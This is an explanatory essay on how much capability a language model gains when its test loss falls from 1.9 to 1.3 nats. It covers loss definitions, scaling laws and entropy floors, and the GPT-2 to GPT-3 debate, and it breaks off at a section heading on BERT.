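# How much capability a language model gains when its test loss falls from 1.9 to 1.3

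## What test loss measures and what would count as a large gain

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The usual measure of how well this has worked is test loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in text it did not train on. A lower test loss means the model predicts that text better.

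AI companies rarely publish the losses of their best models, but two did in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released his company's loss record and argued that developers should adopt loss as a common metric for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Their exchange gives practical importance to the question of whether a fall in test loss from 1.9 to 1.3 makes a model somewhat better at the same things or lets it do things it couldn't do before.

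### The loss of one sentence

In this example, the model is given "The" as the start of the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima." Each word counts as one token, and so does the full stop. The probabilities below are invented.

| Next token | Probability the model gives it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Peru | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 |
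| Lima | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column adds up to about 12.06. Divide by six tokens and the loss is 2.01 nats per token, a nat being the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. (With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) For a text of N tokens the formula is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability of the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 7.5, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the label on OpenAI's chart, is therefore just another name for the loss.

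Test loss also measures how well a model can compress text. An ideal code uses 3 bits for a token the model gives probability 1/8 and 1 bit for a token it gives probability 1/2, so the total loss in bits is the length of the text when compressed using the model's probabilities. This is why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent.

About 70 percent of the loss in the example comes from "capital" and "Peru", and a better model could do little about either. The words "The capital of" don't determine which country comes next. If one such sentence in a hundred continues with "Peru", then 0.01 is the right probability, and a perfect predictor would have the same loss of 4.61 nats at that token. A perfect predictor's average loss on a given kind of text is called the entropy floor of that text. For a record of fair coin tosses, the floor is ln 2, or 0.69 nats per toss, and no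 amount of training gets a model below it in the long run. A model's expected loss is the floor plus an excess from its own errors, and only the excess can shrink. Nobody knows the floor of ordinary text exactly, but researchers estimate it from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or compute.

### Which tokens improved

Raising the model's probability for "Lima" from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the loss on the sentence from 2.01 to 1.78. The loss also falls to 1.78 if "Lima" stays at 0.2 and the probabilities of "is" and the full stop both rise from 0.4 to 0.8. If each model picks its words at random according to its probabilities, the model with the better "Lima" now names the right capital four times in five, while the model with the better grammar still does so only one time in five.

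The loss weighs every token equally, whether it is a comma or the last step of a proof, so the fact about Peru has little effect on the average in a longer text. Over 1,000 tokens, the improvement on "Lima" lowers the average by 0.0014 nats. If 800 of those tokens are easy ones, such as the "of" in "capital of", and the model's probability for each rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the average falls by 0.018 nats. That is more than twelve times as much, but no user would notice the change.

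Easy tokens have little loss left to remove. If a model already assigns a probability of 0.90 to four tokens in five, predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average loss by only 0.08 nats. A fall of 0.6 would have to come mostly from tokens the model was unsure about. Some of those depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as the result of a calculation or the line of code that fixes a bug, but others are a blogger's odd turns of phrase and the names of his friends. A page of advanced mathematics can have a lower loss than a rambling personal blog, because the mathematics is more predictable to a model that has learned the structure of the argument.

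### When two losses are comparable

Test loss depends on the text as well as the model, so the same model has different losses on different texts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organization METR, describes how OpenAI kept the text constant by scoring 13 of its models on one fixed dataset of its own code, which it had held out of training. Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports Kaplan's caveat that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

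The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters as much as the text. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to cut the same page into fewer and longer tokens. Each long token is harder to guess, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the page just as well. The remedy is to divide by something the tokenizer can't alter, such as the number of bytes the text takes up in storage (one byte for an English letter):

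bits per byte = loss in nats per token × 1.44 ÷ average bytes per token

Suppose one model has a loss of 1.9 with tokens averaging 4.0 bytes, and another has a loss of 2.1 with tokens averaging 4.6 bytes. The first comes to 0.69 bits per byte and the second to 0.66, so the second is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token. The lecture notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* point out that anyone can lower a perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary.

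Even OpenAI's chart may have this problem. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the published figures do not correct for the switch. If they don't, and if the newer tokenizer packs more code into each token, then the chart understates how much the later models improved. A fair comparison also holds context length fixed because, as the explainer site Brain Drip notes, a model usually predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text.

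Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model tends to do well on text that resembles what it trained on, so a developer who adds more code to the training mix will see the loss on code fall whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each of those years. Because the training data varied, they scored their small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing losses, although this made the results noisier. By that measure, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold, and better designs increased it 3.7-fold.

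It is less clear how much the choice of test text matters in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text from after every model's training data ended. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly. Losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason to trust a loss from one narrow source less than a loss from several.

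### From prediction to tasks

The companies' published curves describe base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Post-training is everything developers do to a base model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training at all, although post-training teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge.

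People care about downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software, which testers score separately from loss. Post-training can raise a finished model's scores a lot without changing the base model's loss. Raschka still finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity tracks the performance people perceive. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is common, and it is why people would expect a lower loss to make a model more capable.

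Worth how much depends on what "large" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

One kind of gain is a higher score on tasks that the model already partly solves. For example, a model that correctly answered 60 percent of the questions on a law exam might now answer 75 percent correctly. This kind of gain is the easiest to measure and probably the hardest to interpret, since gaining fifteen points on one test may take far more skill than gaining fifteen on another.

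Another is that new tasks become possible. A model that never found a certain kind of software flaw now finds it in 5 percent of attempts. This change looks small on a chart, but it can matter more than the fifteen points on the law exam if answers are easy to check, because a user can run the model a hundred times and keep what works.

The third is reliability. Raising accuracy on invoices from 90 to 99 percent adds only nine points, but it cuts the errors in a batch of a hundred from ten to one, which may determine whether a firm still needs a person to check each invoice. In the edited transcript *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says that coding models improved quite continuously but became truly useful only past a certain level of reliability, so the change felt sudden to users. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, were incrementally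 better than earlier ones yet crossed "an invisible capability line" and could solve much harder coding problems. Both men were judging finished products, so their accounts illustrate how a steady gain can feel sudden but don't establish that lower loss produced it.

### Emergent and incremental gains

An emergent ability is absent in weaker models, present in stronger ones, and can't be predicted by extrapolating the weaker models' scores. An incremental gain continues a trend that was already visible. If the losses of four models fall in equal steps, scores of 20, 28, 37 and 45 percent on some test would be incremental. Scores of 2, 2, 3 and 45 percent would look emergent, even though the final score is the same.

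An ability can be newly possible without being emergent. Suppose the four models succeed in 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4 percent of attempts. The last model can do something the first practically could not, yet the rate quadruples each time, and anyone with enough trials could have predicted the increase. A tester who allowed each model only twenty attempts would most likely record no successes for the first three models and one or two for the last, and might well report a sudden new ability. Similarly, an ability that appears abruptly when scores are plotted against release date may have grown evenly with loss, if the loss itself dropped abruptly between two releases.

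Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Both statements can be true, because researchers can forecast a model's overall strength well and still forecast its particular skills poorly.

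A model's loss doesn't determine what it can do. Loss is an average computed from token probabilities, and the two improved models of the Peru sentence had the same average although only one knew the capital. Ivanov describes a more extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives some real tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. A small change in probability also has no fixed effect on behavior. If a model always outputs its most likely token and gives "Cusco" 0.25 and "Lima" 0.20, it gets the capital wrong every time. Raising "Lima" to 0.26 corrects every answer and lowers the loss on the sentence by about 0.04. The same increase from 0.60 to 0.66 would not have changed any answers. How much ability comes with a lower loss is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence has to come from models for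 which people have measured both.

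## The fall from 1.9 to 1.3 in probability, compute and distance from the floor

When test loss falls by 0.6 nats per token, from 1.9 to 1.3, the effect on the model's probabilities follows directly from the definition of loss. The compute needed, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training, is much less certain. It could be a few dozen times the original compute, or no amount might be enough, depending mostly on where the entropy floor lies.

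### Probability

Perplexity falls from 6.7 to 3.7. The typical probability the model gives the correct token is the inverse of perplexity, so it rises from 0.15 to 0.27, a factor of e^0.6 = 1.82. "Typical" here means the geometric mean, which is the probability that would produce the same loss if the model gave it to every correct token.

The improvement can vary between tokens. If four tokens in five are unchanged, the remaining fifth must improve by 3 nats on average, which is a 20-fold rise in probability, say from 0.04 to 0.80.

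The gain compounds over a passage, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A passage of 100 average tokens becomes e^60 times likelier, or about 10²⁶ times. This factor depends heavily on the passage's length, and over ten tokens it is only about 400. Even the better model gives the 100-token passage a probability of roughly one in 10⁵⁶, so neither model would ever write it by chance. The gain looks smaller when measured by file size. An ideal code needs 274 bits for the passage if it uses the probabilities of the model with a loss of 1.9, and 188 bits if it uses those of the model with a loss of 1.3, so the compressed text shrinks by just under a third.

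### The price in compute without a floor

The best-known early scaling laws come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (The first two names are those of Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic.) They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Test loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, which means that each doubling of one of these lowered the loss by a fixed percentage:

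L = (N₀/N)^0.076

L = (D₀/D)^0.095

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the test loss in nats per token. N is now the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions, and D is the number of training tokens. C is the compute, assuming that the developer divides it well between a larger model and more training. The fitted constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ are 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. Each law applies only when the other quantities aren't limiting the model's performance.

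To find the price of the fall, divide the loss before by the loss after. The constant cancels:

1.9 / 1.3 = (C after / C before)^0.050

The left side is 1.46. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.050, or 20, gives 1.46^20, which is about 2,000 if 1.46 is left unrounded. The same steps give the multiples for model size and data.

| What grows | Exponent | Multiple needed to go from 1.9 to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
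| Parameters, with ample data | 0.076 | about 150 |
| Training tokens, with a large enough model | 0.095 | about 54 |
| Compute, divided well | 0.050 | about 2,000 |

A factor of 2,000 is eleven doublings, each of which removes 3.4 percent of the remaining loss. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.057, from runs in which they did not adjust the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates), and this reduces the factor to about 780.

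A more serious problem is that these formulas have no floor, so they predict that loss would fall to zero with enough compute, which can't happen because text is partly unpredictable. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommends adding training data so slowly as compute grows that, at some scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at about 1.7 nats per token, and the paper expects them to fail at or before that point. It conjectures that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of the text itself, but warns that the location of the crossing is highly uncertain. A loss of 1.3 is well below 1.7, so the figure of 2,000 comes from extending the compute law past the point where the paper expects it to fail.

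### The price with a floor

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with an explicit floor. They had trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. People call the result the Chinchilla law, after the larger model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the floor, which according to the paper is the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

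Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much text, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A loss of 1.9 on this text is therefore slightly better than Chinchilla's predicted loss, and only 0.21 above the floor of 1.69. The other two terms shrink toward zero as the model and its training set grow, but they never become negative, so under the formula no model can reach 1.3 on this text with this tokenizer, however large the model and its training set.

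Other texts have other floors, and code in particular tends to be more predictable than web pages. Suppose that the floor is 1.0 and the exponents stay the same. The removable part of the loss then falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a factor of three. The best division of a compute budget is the one at which shifting a little compute from model size to data, or back, no longer helps. The calculus, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through line by line, implies that the two extra terms then stay in a fixed ratio to each other. Each of them must therefore shrink by a factor of three:

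parameters: 3^(1/0.34) = 25 times as many

training tokens: 3^(1/0.28) = 51 times as many

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it must grow by 25 × 51, or about 1,300 times.

This is close to the 2,000 from the floorless law. The calculation with a floor uses a compute exponent about three times as large, 0.154, but the loss above the floor has to fall by two thirds, whereas the floorless law only requires the total loss to fall by a third. The agreement is partly luck, because a different assumed floor would put the two answers far apart.

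### Whether later fits lower the floor

The original fit was wrong, but correcting it puts a loss of 1.3 even further below the floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colors off a chart in the 2022 paper. When they fitted the same formula to those points, the floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and the exponents became 0.348 and 0.366. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit.

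*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a similar floor on different text. It fitted the Chinchilla formula to 54 training runs on C4, a public collection of web pages, and got a floor of about 1.87 nats, with both exponents at 0.353. All of these floors are far above 1.3, and the two later ones are less than 0.1 nats below 1.9.

The standard error of 0.03 covers the scatter of the data points if the formula is right, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. The color scale that Besiroglu and colleagues decoded runs from 2.00 to 5.00, so the floor is an extrapolation below every loss on the chart. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several rival formulas, though it notes substantial evidence for the Chinchilla one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models rather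 than universal theorems, because different experimental conditions produce different slopes.

A fitted floor can also include more than the entropy of the text. Anything that limited all the models in the experiment equally, such as a short context, would raise it. A model that could read the preceding chapters of a book might predict the next page with a loss below the fitted E. So the fits are good evidence that more of the same training would not have brought those models to 1.3 on web text, but weaker evidence that no other approach could.

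The price is very sensitive to small changes in the assumed floor:

| Assumed floor | Removable loss before | Removable loss after | Compute multiple, original exponents | Compute multiple, refitted exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 38 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1,300 | 470 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 55,000 |
| 1.3 or more | 0.6 or less | none | impossible | impossible |

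The top row probably underestimates the compute required. Researchers fit the floor and the exponents together, and if they forced a lower floor on the same training runs, they would get smaller exponents and therefore a higher compute estimate. The lower rows show that, near the floor, a difference of 0.2 nats in the estimated floor, which nobody can check directly, changes the required compute more than a hundredfold.

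### One fall, several fractions

The fall of 0.6 nats is 32 percent of the starting loss of 1.9, or about a third, but this measures from a loss of zero, which no model can reach on ordinary text. If the floor is 1.0, the fall is 67 percent of the removable loss, meaning the loss above the floor. With the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69, the removable loss is only 0.21. The fall is nearly three times that, so a loss of 1.3 would be below the floor.

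Adding noise to the test shows why the floor matters. Suppose a random digit follows every token of the test text. No model can predict the digits, so the loss on each averages ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The two models' average losses become 2.10 and 1.80, a fall of 14 percent instead of 32. The models, their training and their skill on the real text haven't changed. Yet the floorless compute law, applied to the new losses with its old exponent, would put the increase in compute at about 22 times instead of 2,000.

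In a similar thought experiment, Kaplan and colleagues imagined appending random tokens to the text. They concluded that the distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in it could represent "a significant boost in qualitative performance." They didn't measure such a boost, so the second claim is a conjecture. But the thought experiment does explain why a fall that looks small next to the total loss may be large next to what was left to learn. Developers usually know the total loss but have to guess how much of it the model could still remove.

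### Diminishing returns

Under the floorless law, the fall from 1.9 to 1.3 takes 2,000 times as much compute. The next fall of the same proportion, to 0.89, takes another factor of 2,000, for a total of about four million times the original compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, is the best-known argument that such gains are not worth the compute they take.

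Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the test loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times more compute, as the chart in the 2020 paper shows. Computer scientists roughly count a problem as tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, and as intractable if the compute grows exponentially. A 20th power formally counts as tractable, but Ord notes that the powers seen in practice are rarely higher than 3, and that a problem whose compute grew this steeply would rarely be considered tractable. He also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that in most other parts of life people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. The fall from 1.9 to 1.3 takes about 2,000 times more compute, which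 is slightly less than two generations of models at that rate.

According to the essay, the Chinchilla results look even worse, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight power law. But a floor in the loss would produce that bend. If accuracy means one divided by the removable loss, the original Chinchilla exponents imply that compute grows as about the 6.5th power of accuracy. This is still steep, but the essay's 20th power is higher partly because it counts the unpredictability of text as model error.

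*Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on the writer Gwern's website, argues that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. Returns that shrink as predicted are not a sign that scaling has failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the expected pattern, in which each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. The laws themselves predict shrinking returns, and developers knew this when they decided to build larger models.

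The main reply to Ord is that the effort needed to reduce loss doesn't measure how useful the reduction is. Each digit of a safe's four-digit code might take the same effort to find, but the first three are useless without the fourth. In *How scaling changes model behavior*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that developers are working harder and harder for smaller falls in loss. But he argues that these falls "could be disproportionately valuable," because the last few tokens a model gets wrong may decide whether it solves a hard problem, and because small gains per step multiply over a long task.

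Ord concedes most of this. He writes that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures, and that if revenue grows fast enough with quality, a developer could see increasing returns on its spending. He thinks this explains why people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei found the scaling laws so impressive. Developers had a great deal of room to increase spending, and a big company could pay for even a training run thousands of times larger than any before.

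The two sides disagree less than it first seems. The argument from diminishing returns is that there is a limit to how often compute alone can produce another fall of this size. The reply is only that this limit doesn't show the fall has little value. It doesn't establish that the 0.6 nats are valuable, because a reduction that took 2,000 times more compute could still come mostly from better predictions of punctuation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss leads to better performance on relevant tasks, and wrote that it would be important to find out.

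### Paying with better methods

The loss can also fall without more compute, as the 2022 Chinchilla paper shows. Under the 2020 laws, the best use of ten times more compute was a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more data. The Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. It traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the updates to a network are during training. The earlier team had used one fixed schedule for all its models, which made shorter training runs look less effective than they could have been.

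"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The original formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, and the 2024 refit predicts about 0.03. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. The lower loss required no additional training compute, so the amount of extra compute would have been a very poor guide to the gain in capability. However, one pair of models can't show how many exam points a given drop in loss generally brings, and the extra training text may have taught Chinchilla facts that mattered more for the exam than for predicting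 the average token.

Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown about 4-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Together these give 12-fold annual growth in effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. Algorithms account for about 40 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. At those rates, a factor of 2,000 would take about five and a half years through compute alone and about three years with both. Ord objects that algorithmic progress only divides the compute needed by a constant and does not change the steepness of the curve. That is true of the estimate he uses, but the amount of compute still matters to someone who needs one particular fall in loss. Better data also reduces the compute needed, and by Patel and Han's benchmark measurements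 it has contributed more than better model designs.

Recent evidence suggests that methods and data now matter a great deal. According to Cotra and Denain, loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Under a scaling law, the yearly fall shrinks if compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes. An acceleration therefore means that compute growth has sped up or that the developer has moved to a better scaling curve.

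The published losses can't show which of those two explanations holds for OpenAI, but its competitor Anthropic has provided a clue. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Ord gives a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times as much. Under the floorless law, five times as much compute would lower a loss of 1.9 only to about 1.75.

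## From GPT-2 to GPT-3: the first large gain and the dispute over what it showed

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The step between them is the earliest well-documented case of a large fall in loss accompanied by abilities that surprised people. The fall was not much smaller than the one from 1.9 to 1.3. GPT-3 is far weaker than the systems of 2026, but people still disagree about what it showed.

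### How far the loss fell

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and named the largest GPT-3. All eight had essentially the same design and trained on 300 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in size. Later comparisons rarely isolate the effect of size this well, because data, design and post-training usually change at the same time.

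The paper shows the loss of each model only as a curve on a chart, but it also fits a formula for the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats per token. The formula gives about 1.96 for the second-largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, and about 2.5 for the smallest. The smallest model's actual loss was probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI trained it on far more text than is efficient for its size.

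In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden puts the loss at 2.2 for the model closest in size to GPT-2. GPT-3's loss is just under 0.5 nats lower. GPT-2 itself can be compared directly with GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text. Perplexity there fell from 35.8 to 20.5, a fall in loss of 0.56 nats per word, or roughly 0.4 nats per token, since a GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 words. By either measure, the loss fell somewhat less than the 0.6 nats between 1.9 and 1.3.

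### Which scores rose steadily and which jumped

Brown and colleagues tested the models mainly by few-shot prompting. They wrote a prompt with typically 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, followed by a new case, and let the model continue the text. They did not adjust the model's weights for the task.

Most scores rose fairly smoothly with size. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, climbed without a visible break to 71.2 percent. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4 percent, against a previous record of 68.0. The solved examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy on that test by almost 20 percent and raised GPT-3's by 10 percent, so the ability to use examples also grew with size.

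The paper also reports a test in which roughly 80 Americans per model judged whether short news articles were written by a person or a machine. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Parameters | Approximate loss | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.5 | 76% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.2 | 62% |
| 13 billion | 2.0 | 55% |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 52% |

Arithmetic scores rose sharply between the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3. The smaller model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10 percent of the time. GPT-3 got 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80 percent on three-digit addition and 94 percent on three-digit subtraction, though only about a quarter of four-digit problems. Memorization explains little of this, since the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of their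 three-digit additions and found only 17. Results were similar on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. All the smaller models scored almost exactly at chance, while GPT-3 closed nearly half the gap between chance and the best existing system on the hardest round. Other abilities did not appear in any model in the family, such as spelling a reversed word forwards.

Part of the jump comes from the spacing of the models. Each of the first seven is two or three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the seventh. By the paper's formula, that last step lowered the loss by 0.23 nats, nearly twice as much as any earlier step. A score that rose steeply but continuously would seem to jump across such a gap.

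Finnveden corrected for this by plotting the scores against loss instead of size. He sorted the tests into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the best possible score. Most categories then improved along roughly straight lines and at similar rates. Arithmetic, word unscrambling and ANLI still didn't, so uneven spacing can't fully explain their results. Improvement in the average over all tests also seemed to speed up near the end, but much of that was because ten of the tests were arithmetic. The speed-up was much milder when each category counted equally. Finnveden thought that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the right method, and that broad ability was unlikely to improve as suddenly. Three exceptions out of 11 is a small sample, though, and OpenAI had chosen the tests partly because they were neither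 trivial nor hopeless for models of the time.

### Gwern's question about the next fall

The essayist Gwern drew a much stronger conclusion from the same results. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) defends the view that ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge from simple networks as developers train them at ever larger scale. Gwern argues that a model first learns letter frequencies and spelling, which lower its loss a great deal. Later lessons require more understanding and lower the loss much less. If a model picks "he" or "she" at random for someone called Janelle, any reader will notice, but learning the right pronoun lowers the loss on that sentence by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern concludes that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable, because a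 model can only achieve them by getting such things right.

Before GPT-3, Gwern found this argument logical but unconvincing. He thought it could be true but useless if a model needed more text than exists, or vastly more compute, to reach the valuable bits. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, and he knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen at that scale. He put the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 50 percent, and estimated that another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, a further drop of about 30 percent. He said he didn't know what abilities that would bring.

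The 50 percent figure almost certainly comes from mixing units. Gwern converted GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 with a base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.3 bits, but GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the fall was about 25 percent. The next fall Gwern projected would therefore be slightly larger in proportion than the one that had impressed him, not smaller as he presented it, and close to the 32 percent fall from 1.9 to 1.3. His extrapolation is less certain, because it uses a scaling law with no floor on the loss, and GPT-3 was already near 1.7 nats, the level at which, according to the original scaling-law paper, its formulas should stop working.

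Gwern didn't think a loss figure could show what a model would be able to do. In a later online debate he wrote that nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character on the Penn Treebank explains why a model at that level should be useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. He said he could extrapolate the loss further down, but couldn't tell from it when a model would be able to break into computers or support a business. So he was very confident that lower loss would bring new abilities, but he refused to name them. This makes his position hard to refute, and it also means that a later success for scaling doesn't confirm any particular link between a loss and an ability.

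### Four steps, and the one in dispute

The most careful reply came from a blogger who had spent years reading the output of these models, partly by running a text-writing bot on Tumblr and upgrading it to each larger model as it came out. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss simply by adding compute and data, so somebody will.
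2. The loss may go on falling all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities. Perfect prediction would include, for example, the ability to write a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry.
4. As the loss falls, models get smarter fast enough for it to matter.

He accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. A guarantee about perfect prediction doesn't establish how quickly models improve on the way there. The scaling laws matter a great deal if a noticeably smarter model takes ten times more compute, but not if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more. He also described a worse possibility, in which most of the abilities people care about appear only as the loss falls the last tiny amount to its floor. Differences in that range could be so small that testers would need far larger test sets to distinguish them from noise.

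Gwern and nostalgebraist both think that the most valuable abilities account for very little of the total loss. Gwern concludes that even a small fall in loss is valuable, while nostalgebraist concludes that developers may never reach those abilities. They disagree about the order in which a model learns. Reasoning comes last if the model must first learn all the easy regularities, but it can improve while the loss is still well above its floor if the model learns a little of everything at once. GPT-3 is evidence for the second view, at least for arithmetic, because it learned three-digit addition while its handling of punctuation, names and facts could still improve a lot.

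nostalgebraist himself gave a good reason to expect a model to learn everything at once. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers its loss by 0.69 nats, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by only 0.02. Training therefore rewards early progress on a weak skill more than further improvement in a strong one. He inferred that models become passable at nearly everything while still small and then improve slowly as they grow. In his view, larger models "de-noise" abilities that small ones already have.

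A test with American presidents supports him. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to understand the order. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and checked how highly they ranked each correct name. The small models often had the correct name among their ten most likely guesses, but not first. Their knowledge had been growing gradually, but a test that counted only first answers could not measure this.

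### The evidence from BERT

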